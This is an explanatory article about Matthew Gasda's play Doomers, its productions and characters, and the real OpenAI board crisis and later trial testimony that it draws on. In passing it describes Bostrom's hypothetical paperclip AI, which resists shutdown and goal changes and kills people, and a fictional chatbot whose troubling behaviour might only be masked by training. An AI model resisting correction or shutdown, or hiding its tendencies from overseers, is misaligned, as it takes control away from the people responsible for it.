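# Matthew Gasda's play Doomers and the OpenAI board crisis

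## What was the OpenAI board crisis, and how did it become a play?

*Doomers* is a two-act play by the New York playwright Matthew Gasda about the night an artificial intelligence company's board fires its chief executive. The company, MindMesh, and its chief executive, Seth, are fictional. They are loosely based on OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge five days later.

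### The five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Fortune (2023), its founders chose that form because Google had just bought the AI laboratory DeepMind for $600 million and they feared a monopoly. OpenAI later added a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, who answer to shareholders, OpenAI's directors were responsible for its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and they could remove the chief executive without asking the investors first.

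The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told him the news, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman’s ousting from OpenAI has entered the cultural zeitgeist*. Publicly, the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity. Mira Murati, the chief technologist, became interim chief executive, but by Monday the board had replaced her in that role with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

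By then the board was losing control. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI team, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go. The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, written before the outcome was settled, reports that more than 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. AFP's *New play takes on OpenAI drama and AI's existential questions* (2025) also describes "intense pressure" from Microsoft and other investors. Five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and almost the entire board gave up its seats.

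The directors had explained so little that outsiders supplied their own explanations, and the most popular was a fight between two camps. The safety camp thinks advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and wants to slow, constrain or stop it. The acceleration camp wants AI built as fast as possible, for its benefits or to beat rivals. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist in the acceleration camp, posted "E/acc!", short for "effective accelerationism", on the Saturday after the firing. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds AI safety research and had ties to some of OpenAI's directors.

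In this quarrel, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity. The word is half mocking, though some doomers use it for themselves. People in the field also compare their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Most of them are thinking of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine at least as capable as people at nearly all mental tasks. Both camps tend to think AGI is close, as the Edinburgh article points out, but they disagree about what follows.

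The technical side of the worry is called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is intelligent enough, it works out that people might switch it off or change its goal, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use. It kills everyone, without malice. Characters in *Doomers* argue about dangers of this kind for most of the evening.

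### A playwright of scenes and memes

Gasda comes from Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, a former steel town, and has staged plays in New York since about 2015. By the autumn of 2023 he had written about 17, according to The Millions' *The Timely Provocations of Matthew Gasda* (2023). He put on most of the early ones in apartments and lofts with little scenery, and his casts mixed trained and untrained actors, who wore more or less their own clothes.

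His breakthrough was *Dimes Square* (2022), named after a small patch of downtown Manhattan whose name came to mean, during the pandemic, a crowd of young writers, artists and people who wanted to be near them. In the play, a group of them sit in a Chinatown loft, take drugs and compete. Gasda told Waite (2025), in *Dimes Square playwright Matthew Gasda’s latest play explores a crisis in AI*, that he had heard the name before he knew what it referred to. He joked at a party that he would write a play called *Dimes Square*, someone told him it was a terrible idea, and he took that as a good sign. He tried out drafts at Monday-night readings, where people from the scene listened and drank, and he cast some of them as versions of themselves.

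*Zoomers*, named after the slang for the generation born around the turn of the century, followed in 2023. By then Gasda had a method, which he describes in the Spectator essay *Doomers looks at what AI means for the future*. He takes something already circulating as a meme ("downtown, Gen Z, polyamory" are his examples) and looks for what is "surprising or human" in it. His earlier plays were "tightly sealed hermetic family and relationship dramas", he told Sproul in *An Interview with Playwright Matthew Gasda*, but the success of *Dimes Square* drew him towards current events.

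The form, however, stayed much the same. Gasda told Sproul that his work before *Dimes Square* showed people talking in living spaces, with little plot and a good deal of psychology, and *Doomers* fits that description too. The real crisis lasted five days, with resignations, job offers and negotiations, but the play covers only the first night, in two rooms. In Act One, Seth and his inner circle of four colleagues plan his return in his "war room". In Act Two, the five members of the MindMesh board argue without Seth over what they have done.

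Gasda could not fill the cast with the people he was writing about, as he had for *Dimes Square*. "Real tech people are way busier than scene-y writers," he told Waite.

### From a joke to 35 drafts

On the night OpenAI's board fired Altman, Gasda was on stage in *Zoomers*. Someone, he says he forgets who, suggested *Doomers* as a joke, and he thought it was a good one. He followed the story over the weekend and noticed that it had "a very dramatic beat structure", with a new turn every hour, although nobody outside seemed to know what was going on.

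That gave him a title and a situation but little for the characters to say. He found the material for their dialogue through a chance meeting. A friend of a friend, a law professor doing unpaid work on AI regulation, had a large loft in Tribeca and was hosting another of Gasda's plays there. After one performance, Gasda pitched his idea of staging the night of the firing to some of the professor's friends from big AI companies, who knew *Dimes Square*. They talked for three hours, mostly about ways the world might end.

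Gasda told Waite that the part of the play where the characters trade arcane doom scenarios came "straight out of this conversation". He gave two examples to Kulp (2025), in *Sam Altman’s brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic*: the probability that aliens are guarding the planet and would step in to stop a nuclear war, and the probability that an AI would commit suicide if it became too intelligent. He also told Kulp that the people in the conversation seemed "just like everybody else", except that they were planning for the end of the world and might be working on the thing that caused it.

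He then read books and blogs and watched recorded interviews. As word of the project spread, he also informally interviewed people in the AI world and read the script aloud with AI professionals to check that the dialogue and situations were believable. He wrote 35 drafts by his own count. After a preview in August 2024, he made more trips to San Francisco and rewrote the play again before it opened in January 2025. Isobel McCrum, who co-produced the later London run, also consulted closely on the script, according to BroadwayWorld's *DOOMERS Will Make its UK Premiere in September* (2025). She is an AI specialist at Microsoft, the company whose job offer helped bring Altman back.

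This is a lot of research for a small theatre company, but it was about how a group of people talk. Gasda told Sproul that he had never met Altman, and he told Kulp that many of the real board members were "quite opaque", which left him free to invent. He told TechCrunch that he wanted enough realism not to lose the people who know what an AI company's boardroom is like, though he was not trying to make a documentary. Altman got a copy of the script before the premiere, but Gasda did not know whether he had read it and suspected that it had reached an assistant.

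### The chatbots in the programme

The programme for *Doomers* credits two chatbots as dramaturgs, ChatGPT from OpenAI and Claude from its rival Anthropic. A dramaturg is a script adviser who researches a play's background and questions the writer about the drafts. Theatregoers could reasonably take the credit as a joke, a confession or marketing.

When the New York Times critic asked about the credit, the play's publicist called it "a tongue-in-cheek joke" (*Doomers Review Hunkered Down Debating the Peril and Promise of A I*, 2025). The publicist said Gasda had "played around" with the two chatbots and asked them questions to understand the technology he was writing about.

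Gasda told Kulp that he had used AI for background questions, as the publicist said, and also to come up with names. Claude also wrote a parable for a scene near the end, in which someone asks the company's chatbot, also called MindMesh, for an allegory of itself. The chatbot compares itself to the "gardener of Babylon". Kulp reports that the parable makes up a large part of a key monologue.

The dramaturg credit is more accurate than the publicist allowed, in that answering background questions is close to what a human dramaturg does. But "dramaturg" is too modest a word for writing part of a monologue, which is an author's job. The accounts point to one passage by Claude in a full-length play, and nothing in them suggests that a chatbot drafted the rest. The borrowing suits the scene, because when the fictional chatbot describes itself, the audience hears what a real one produced, even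 if the real one came from a competitor of the company Gasda was portraying.

In his Spectator essay, Gasda writes that he used large language models (the kind of system behind both chatbots), especially while preparing *Doomers*. They seemed to extend his mind up to a point, but beyond it he felt "a deep, structural idiocy setting in".

### Where it has played

Gasda directed the first production, with two actors sharing each of the ten roles. It opened on 31 January 2025, after a press night the evening before, at artXnyc, a gallery on West 14th Street in Manhattan. The production then moved to his company's home, the Brooklyn Center for Theatre Research, in an industrial loft in Greenpoint. BroadwayWorld's *Matthew Gasda's OpenAI-Inspired Boardroom Drama DOOMERS Begins Performances This Month* lists dates only through 22 February, but Venis, in *Doomers*, and Scott, in *Macrodoses #6*,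 both say the Brooklyn run ended on 19 April. In May, RealClearBooks' *The Millennial Darkness of Matthew Gasda* (2025) still listed the play in the company's repertory.

San Francisco, OpenAI's home city, had its own production while the New York one was still running. Ash Baker directed it at the Pallas Gallery on Geary Boulevard, where previews began on 6 March 2025 and the play opened on 8 March and closed on 22 March. Sam Hyrkin played Seth, as he had in New York. Happening Next's *DOOMERS [SAN FRANCISCO]* still credits the chatbots in its cast list.

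Two productions abroad followed in September. One was part of the Sydney Fringe Festival, and Australian Stage's *DOOMERS* lists its venues as Two80 Cabaret and the Tom Mann Theatre. After the matinee on 7 September, the organisers held a panel on Australia's AI industry, where the actors put questions from the script to a cybersecurity professor and three other specialists. The other production ran in London from 18 September to 3 October 2025 at the Rose Lipman Building in Hackney, a Brutalist former library with a 60-seat theatre. It was directed by Zsuzsa Magyar, who had played Alina, MindMesh's head of safety, in New York.

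*Doomers* returned to Manhattan in February 2026, at 13 West 17th Street. Gasda's company had moved that year to a new space near Union Square and dropped "Brooklyn" from its name. Happening Next's *DOOMERS* gives 27 February as the closing date. Eventbrite's *DOOMERS*, the ticket page for this run, advertises a return "after runs in San Francisco, Sydney, and Stockholm", but Stockholm is probably a mistake. Gasda told Waite in September 2025 that the play then running there was *Dimes Square*, performed in Swedish by a local cast of influencers, writers and stage actors. The ticket page also omits London, where *Doomers* did play.

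The February 2026 performances of *Doomers* are the most recent on record. Eventbrite's *Matthew Gasda (CTR)* did not list the play among the shows the company had on sale at the start of June 2026. Applause Books published Gasda's *Dimes Square and Other Plays* in 2023, too early to include *Doomers*.

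## How does the play portray the safety and acceleration camps?

In Act One, Seth argues for acceleration, and Alina, MindMesh's chief safety officer, argues for safety. The division is less clear in Act Two. Although the MindMesh board fired a reckless chief executive, only some of its members belong to the safety camp, and one man in the room thinks the technology is no good.

The script does not seem to be in print, so any account of the plot must rely on interviews with Gasda and on reviews and reports by people who saw the play in New York, San Francisco, Sydney or London. These sources differ on some details.

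### Act One: Seth's war room

Late at night, Seth sits in his San Francisco home with Myra, Jeff, Sanjay and Alina. They have to work out how to answer the board, and Alina's objections keep raising the harder question of whether Seth should get the company back at all.

The play is vague about why the board fired Seth. Kruger (2025), in *West Coast Premiere of ‘Doomers’ by Matthew Gasda at Pallas Gallery*, says it was for abusing his colleagues and ignoring guard rails. The London reviewer in BroadwayWorld's *DOOMERS, Rose Lipman Building* (2025) understood that Seth had withheld information about what the chatbot could do, and complained that the details never come out. The audience therefore can't check the charge and has to judge Seth by how he argues.

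Seth also resents the company's structure. MindMesh began as a nonprofit, with a board whose job was to oversee the people building AGI. PULP's *Sydney Fringe Festival* quotes an exchange in which one character, evidently Seth, boasts that they are creating the greatest company in the world. When another character points out that he signed off on being a nonprofit, he replies that he "famously" regrets the decision.

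The five shout at each other but agree about much of what the technology could do. According to Local News Matters, they all expect it to bring abundance and end poverty, hunger and disease. They also all accept that it could help bioterrorists, destroy jobs on a huge scale, or reduce humans to something like pets. They disagree about how much weight to give the benefits and the risks. Two people could both put the chance of extinction at 10% and still disagree if one thinks ending disease is worth that risk and the other thinks nothing could make up for everyone's death.

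### Seth's argument

TechCrunch reports several of Seth's lines. With the point about foreign rivals that Monaghan (2025), in *Doomers records our AI angst*, heard on stage, they make an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. It is human to pursue excellence, and MindMesh has done so with such success that the board fired Seth "for creating miracles".
2. Other people will build AGI whatever MindMesh does. Russia and China will carry on if the West stops, and sooner or later a "bad" AGI will go rogue.
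3. The defence against a bad AGI is a benevolent American one. MindMesh is the world's "immune system".
4. Work on alignment would hold MindMesh back, and is a "poor use of a sacred resource" (presumably computing power, which AI companies never have enough of).
5. So "the only thing to do is outcompete and out-engineer".

Seth assumes that MindMesh's AGI would be benevolent, but he wants to skimp on alignment, the work that would make it so. Without that work, he has no reason to expect the AGI to protect anyone, and it could turn out to be the rogue one, just as a real immune system can attack its own body.

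His point about rivals is harder to dismiss. If MindMesh stopped alone, the others might well carry on, and the world would be no safer. But every rival can reason the same way, and each one that does speeds up the race it uses as an excuse. The argument is a good one against stopping alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement between the companies or their governments to slow down together.

Seth doesn't seem to believe that defence is the main reason to build AGI. When Alina asks him why AGI is the goal, he answers, "because it will be awesome". On that reasoning, he would still want to build it if nobody needed it for defence.

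Myra and Jeff mostly back him, even though he insults them. They talk about a future in which AI cures diseases and makes travel between planets possible. Alina replies, "You make it sound like a genie in a bottle." Her comparison is fair, if limited. In the stories, the genie can grant the wish, but the wisher suffers because the genie is powerful and doesn't share his goals. Listing more benefits of AI doesn't address that danger.

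### Alina's argument

Alina's best evidence comes from transcripts of conversations involving MindMesh's engineers, apparently with the chatbot. She found strange and troubling messages in them. Seth assures the team that these are bugs, which programmers can fix, but Alina thinks they are fundamental characteristics of the intelligence.

It matters a great deal which of them is right. If the messages come from a bug, someone can fix it and the company can carry on at full speed. If they come from something learned throughout the system, training it to stop producing them might only make the chatbot look better behaved, without removing the tendency behind them.

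Alina's most quoted line gives a reason to expect the worse case. "It's ugly to build God," she says, "because we're so ugly, and it's based on us." Systems like MindMesh's learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of cruelty and deceit. Alina thinks a machine made from this material would keep our faults while having far more power than we do. Her argument is incomplete, because the same writing also contains kindness and good sense, and the engineers have some control over which of these the machine picks up. Alina and Seth's real disagreement is about how much control the engineers have, and neither can prove their view to the other in conversation.

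Alina also tells her colleagues about her recurring, disturbing dreams, one of them vividly sexual, according to the New York Times critic in *Doomers Review* (2025). The dreams show what it is like to work every day on something that terrifies her, though they are worth nothing as evidence about AI. She worries that people will lose their identities to AI, so an obvious question is why she stays in a senior job at a company building it. The London reviewer also noticed an implied affair with Jeff, the lead engineer.

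Seth mostly answers Alina with jabs. He tells her she should have had "Elon's [Musk's] baby when he wanted to" and, in a line that Youngish Perspective's *REVIEW: Doomers* (2025) picks out, "If you believe in God, you have nothing to worry about." That might comfort someone who trusts God to look after the world, but it doesn't answer Alina, who is talking about a god that Seth's own staff are building.

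He could make a better reply by pointing out that the chatbot can't yet do high-school calculus, as one character mentions. If that is true, fears of extinction seem premature, but it also weakens Seth's grand claims for the technology.

Reports differ on whether the other three take sides. Kulp saw Seth and Myra on one side and Alina and a Stanford AI lawyer, probably Sanjay, on the other. In the London production, Myra came across as a mediator. *A Wild Struggle for the Future* (Waldron, 2025) describes all three as trying to reconcile Seth and Alina, "with little luck". Seth and Alina are no closer to agreement when the act ends, and none of the five appears again.

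### Act Two: the boardroom

After the interval, five new characters, Eli, Harriet, Charlie, Mei and Richard, sit around a different table. Kruger says their meeting happens at the same time as Seth's, but BroadwayWorld's London reviewer took it to be a day later. They have already decided to remove Seth. As messages keep coming in about how angry people are, they have to decide whether to stand by that decision, how to run MindMesh without him, and what to tell the public.

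The board members fear very different things. One fear is that Seth will take revenge on those who betrayed him. Another, in the words of one character, is that "we're gonna get wiped out by a competitor species". The publicity for the first production, on BroadwayWorld, promised a board of "backstabbers, ethicists, and autistics", which suggests a divided group.

Eli, a version of the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the doomer in the full sense. He wants OpenAI closed before it ends the world. In his view, firing Seth achieves very little, because a more careful chief executive would build the same machine, perhaps a year or two later, and it would still kill everyone.

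Harriet and Charlie seem to be the directors concerned with oversight, a much more modest aim. "We're here to oversee and reduce risk and potential malfeasance," one board member says. A director can believe that MindMesh should build AGI, but that nobody should build it without supervision or while keeping things from the board. This position has a practical weakness, because overseers must be able to say what the chief executive did wrong if other people are to accept their judgment. Kruger reports that the MindMesh board spends much of its time on public relations and semantics.

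Mei, a 25-year-old start-up founder who has already made her millions and retired, brings the acceleration camp's promises into the boardroom in a more personal form than Seth's. A member of her family has died, and she wishes that AI could have saved them. Myra and Jeff talk about cured diseases as a wonder of the future, but for Mei a cure that comes too late means a death in her own family. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to consider the people who will die of things it might have cured, and Mei seems to make this point better than anyone in Seth's war room, even though she sits on the board that fired him.

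Richard, a veteran of the 1990s internet business, belongs to neither camp. He is an investor who can attend board meetings as an observer but is not a full director. He thinks MindMesh's technology is poor and will only ever produce outstanding pornography. Seth and Eli both believe that AI is about to change everything, which Richard doubts. If he is right, the people in both rooms have badly overestimated their own importance. He has no more proof than they do, but his skepticism is useful to hear after an hour of talk about gods and species.

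The characters trade doom scenarios that Gasda took from his evening with AI insiders, including the guardian aliens and the suicidal AI, though both of these are ways in which humanity might be spared. Nobody could test either idea, yet the characters discuss their probabilities as if they were ordinary business forecasts. A p(doom) based partly on guesses like these can look far more precise than it is.

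### Mushrooms, bubble tea and "Chaos mode"

Most of the comedy comes from the contrast between what the characters discuss and how they behave. They order tacos and bubble tea by app while they talk about extinction, and in Sydney they charged the bubble tea to the company. The board members rely on Celsius, an energy drink, and take magic mushrooms in the boardroom. The script also includes jokes about ketamine and polycules (groups of people linked by open relationships). One character says, "I know drinking is low status, but I really need a drink," and the characters in both rooms drink a fair amount of gin or wine.

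The characters' clothes also signal their status. Monaghan noticed that the top performers wear dressing gowns, or socks with sandals, because they are too important for suits. In Sydney, one man wore a "Jedi Master" T-shirt. The characters call themselves "rock stars". Seth texts the Department of Defense, and his colleagues have to stop him tweeting "Chaos mode".

In the Sydney production's darkest joke, a young character hooked on stimulants nearly choked to death while the others were distracted. They believed they were deciding whether humanity would survive, but they failed to look after someone in the same room.

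The satire casts doubt on whether people like this should be making the decision, and the two camps come off about equally badly in that respect. Gasda told Kulp he wanted to show that "they get hungry, they fart, they have needs", and that they are insecure. Venis credits him with not dividing the characters into good and evil. Alina's dread is easier to sympathize with than Seth's vanity, but Gasda gives her no power. None of this shows whether AI is dangerous, since Eli and Seth could each be ridiculous and still be right.

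### Why nothing is settled

Near the end of the play, after two acts of argument, the characters turn for perspective to the chatbot they have been arguing about, and it gives them a parable about itself.

The board never reaches an answer of its own. Local News Matters describes the board members planning how to fight the bad publicity, but London Box Office's *DOOMERS at Rose Lipman Building* concludes that "capitulation to Seth's ego seems the likely outcome". Audiences who remember the real crisis will probably assume that ending.

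Gasda told AFP that the lack of resolution was "very intentional". He thinks there is "no rational way of really grappling with the consequences" of AI, and said of his characters, "No one breaks through the doors and solves the problem for them." The play's structure prevents a resolution because Seth never defends himself to the people who fired him, so neither side can change the other's mind.

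Gasda told the opening-night audience in San Francisco that the play was a classical story about who sits on the throne and who gets pushed off it, "our version of 'Hamlet' and 'Macbeth'". It is a little odd, then, that Doomers ends with the throne still empty, when both Shakespeare plays fill it in the last scene. This ending keeps the attention on the argument about AI rather than on who won.

### What Gasda thinks

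Gasda has said he came to the subject more through Altman than through AI. He told Sproul that Altman seemed a "deeply Shakespearean, Renaissance figure". By the time the play opened, though, he had strong opinions about AI, which he set out in The Spectator in February 2025.

Gasda's main target there was Bay Area rationalism, the habit of treating every question, including the end of the world, as a matter of calculation. He wrote that nearly everyone in AI had a model of how likely doom was, but nobody seemed to have any feeling for why they should back away. They had no sense of taboo, he wrote, and little interest in history or art. His complaint covers both camps, because he thinks accelerationists and doomers rely on the same kind of calculation even when they reach opposite conclusions.

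Gasda also thought the industry's leaders said "all the right things" about caution while competition drove them to go faster, and that no laws gave the public a say. He said writing the play had made it "difficult not to become a doomer myself".

Gasda's own argument for worrying about AI is closer to the rationalists' than he admits. He calls AI "viral intelligence". A virus isn't fully alive and feels nothing, but it copies itself and does harm, and Gasda thinks AI could also follow its imperatives without being conscious. Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates much the same point. Gasda reached it with Faust and Frankenstein in mind, but the people he calls shallow had been writing about the same danger for years.

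He also didn't want to get rid of chatbots, which he found useful. He wrote that if progress froze where it was, their makers would have made a major contribution to civilization. If it continued, he saw two possibilities. The worst was Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the best was the world of *WALL-E*, the Pixar film in which machines do everything for people who have grown fat and helpless.

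By April his attention had moved from extinction to class. Writing in UnHerd after the San Francisco previews, Gasda (2025) compared the city's technologists to the Shakers, a sect that flourished in the 19th century, expected the end times and withdrew from the world to live by strict discipline. He called the technologists "Shakers without God", or rather with a god they had yet to build, which is close to Alina's line. He now feared that a small class of people would live longer, healthier lives behind the protection of AI while everyone else became redundant. He also admits that he liked feeling "like a god or alien observing humans" as he rode through poor neighbourhoods in a driverless taxi.

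In September 2025 Gasda sounded calmer. He told Waite that people naturally become doomers when they first read about AI, then moderate. He now expected a "slow dystopia" rather than Skynet, with gradual changes taking away things people care about without ending the world. He partly credited writing the play for this shift, because he'd had to make some characters mock others for being doomers and take each viewpoint seriously.

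The dates don't quite fit that explanation. By February he had written his 35 drafts, including the mockery, and was still saying the work had nearly made him a doomer, so his views must have moderated at least partly after that. The change is also smaller than it looks, since a slow dystopia is not far from the *WALL-E* future he had already called the best case. He seems to have become less afraid of sudden catastrophe while disliking the likely future about as much as before.

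He had also turned against doomerism itself. He told Waite that it strips people of agency and becomes "a kind of nihilistic joke" in which everything is over and there is no point in trying. A slow dystopia at least gives people time to adapt and change course. This is a good objection to fatalism, and some doomers are fatalists, but it works less well against someone like Eli, who wants the companies shut down and so must think there is still time to do it.

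## How closely does the play follow what happened at OpenAI?

Gasda took his opening situation from the real crisis, in which a nonprofit's board fired a famous chief executive and said very little about why. He invented much of the rest. His biggest changes are to the board's members and their worries.

### Who is who

TechCrunch reported that half of the ten characters are based on real people, though its article names six people. The press did not always say whom each character was based on, so the matches marked "probably" are inferred by elimination.

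| Character | Part in the play | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | fired chief executive | Sam Altman |
| Myra | senior colleague who backs Seth | Mira Murati |
| Jeff | lead engineer | Greg Brockman (probably) |
| Alina | chief safety officer | none named |
| Sanjay | Stanford lawyer (probably) | invented type |
| Harriet | director | Helen Toner (probably) |
| Charlie | director | Adam D'Angelo (probably) |
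| Eli | doomer on the board | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Mei | 25-year-old retired founder | invented type |
| Richard | investor and board observer | invented type |

Act One follows the real events more closely than Act Two. Gasda told TechCrunch that Seth was perhaps his truest portrait, while people who know the Bay Area would recognize the lawyer, the founder and the investor.

The play's board resembles OpenAI's much less closely. In its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) listed four directors: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Toner, from a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Gasda seems to have kept two of them. He gave the other places to a young millionaire, an investor and Yudkowsky, who was never on the board. Eli's fear of extinction therefore runs through the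 whole second act, although the real directors have hardly mentioned such a fear when explaining their reasons.

Myra differs from her model more than any other character does. She sides with Seth, but Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman. In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that most or all of the screenshots he passed to the board came from Murati, according to the partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In recorded testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

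Yet Murati was also texting Altman while he was out of his job. He asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," in an exchange that Newsday (2026) says inspired countless memes. She had helped the board make its case, accepted the interim job and stayed in touch with the man she was replacing, so her real role was more complicated than that of a loyal deputy.

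### The missing scientist

No press account of the cast names a counterpart for Sutskever, and none of the ten characters whom reviewers describe resembles him closely. Without a published script, it is hard to be sure that the play has no such character. Gasda's essay for The Spectator lists "Sam Altman and Ilya, Myra and Greg" as celebrities who call themselves "rock stars" in his play. But the list mixes real names with what looks like a character's name, so Gasda may have been thinking of the real people.

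Sutskever is a strange person to leave out, since he wrote the case against Altman, voted to fire him and told him of the decision. He then said he regretted his part in the firing and voted to bring Altman back, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

The play would need a different structure if it included a character based on Sutskever. Gasda keeps Seth's friends in one room and his judges in another, and nobody belongs to both groups, whereas Sutskever belonged to both at OpenAI. A character like him would make the firing a betrayal by someone who had built the company with Seth, and he could carry the argument from one room to the other. Alina, who works for Seth and doubts him, has a little of this role, but she has no vote.

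In the play, an outsider named Eli argues that the company should close. According to Sutskever, Toner, one of the real directors, came close to that view for reasons related to OpenAI's promise to the public. After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would defeat its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

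### What the directors objected to

Reviewers disagree about why the MindMesh board fired Seth, and reporters covering the play gave similarly mixed reasons for the real firing. TechCrunch cited mishandling of safety and "abusive, toxic behavior", and AFP cited a lack of transparency and a rush to release products.

The directors' first complaint was about Altman's honesty. Their public statement added that his lack of candour was "hindering" the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". This is a complaint about oversight, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them what is going on.

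Sutskever had made the same complaint to the three independent directors in a 52-page memo they had requested. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire him. He testified that he had been considering this for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

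In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker about the memos and others that OpenAI staff had compiled. They called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had taken many of the memo's allegations from Murati and had not checked them with the other people involved. "It didn't occur to me," he said. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of a safety review for the new GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

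Murati's later testimony repairs some of this damage, because she described her own dealings with Altman. Toner and McCauley also gave evidence. Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley listed similar concerns and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

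Altman denied it under oath, citing "misunderstandings" and saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial did not resolve this dispute. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and the jury rejected the claim as filed too late, without ruling on its merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

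The witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI to start AI companies. But Sutskever told the court he still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company.

### The later board's defence

After Altman returned, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, they attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors. They found that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. They concluded that the previous board had the right to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".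 The new directors declared full confidence in him and returned him to the board.

Toner and McCauley gave their side in The Economist in 2024. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had led the review for the new board, replied that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. This is a weak answer to Toner, who complained that Altman had been dishonest with the board. The lawyers did not rule out dishonesty as a cause, and even concluded that the old board's public statement, which questioned Altman's candour, had accurately described its reasons for firing him.

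The new board's claims about how the old one had behaved were better supported. WilmerHale found that the directors had hurried, had not held a full inquiry and had given Altman no chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" that the directors had announced.

The public can judge the review only from OpenAI's summary, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, though he was too far removed by then to assess the investigation.

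### Safety, honesty or control?

The evidence most directly suggests that the directors acted over honesty. But they cared about honesty because they had to control OpenAI, and they had that job because its founders thought AGI could be dangerous. Similarly, a hospital's trustees might dismiss a manager for hiding infection figures without believing that any particular ward was unsafe. They would be acting over honesty, but honesty would matter because of patients' safety.

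McCauley made this connection at the trial when she said the directors increasingly doubted that they had meaningful oversight of the company's commercial arm at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. So the directors could have had safety in mind even if WilmerHale is right that no dangerous product prompted the firing.

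The crisis was also a plainer struggle over who ran OpenAI. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. A few weeks later, he and Toner both opposed Altman. The weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

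Gasda favours the reading that the crisis was about safety. His characters spend two acts on whether anyone should build AGI, and he leaves the charge against Seth so vague that honesty can't become the main issue. The play gives more attention to control, through Seth's regret about the nonprofit and the directors' talk of oversight. Someone who knew the crisis only from *Doomers* would probably think the board fired its chief executive because it feared the end of the world. The real dispute was closer to ordinary office politics, with screenshots, disappearing emails and executives comparing what their boss had told each of them.

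### After the first night

The play stops before the staff revolt and Altman's return, so the audience never sees the directors lose. Messages about public anger reach the boardroom in Act Two and hint at trouble.

The directors lost partly because they had misjudged the staff. Sutskever said he had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilize the company, and that they gave important people no warning. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

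The directors said little in reply. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, written soon after Altman's return, argues that "their silence doomed them". They had a 52-page case, but much of it was secondhand, and publishing it could have exposed Murati, their new interim chief executive, as the main source. That may be one reason they kept it private.

Microsoft's offer then made the threat to resign believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft wanted to stabilize OpenAI and had prepared to hire Altman and his staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News. Whatever he intended, the plan weakened the position of the directors, who had the legal right to choose a chief executive but couldn't stop employees from leaving.

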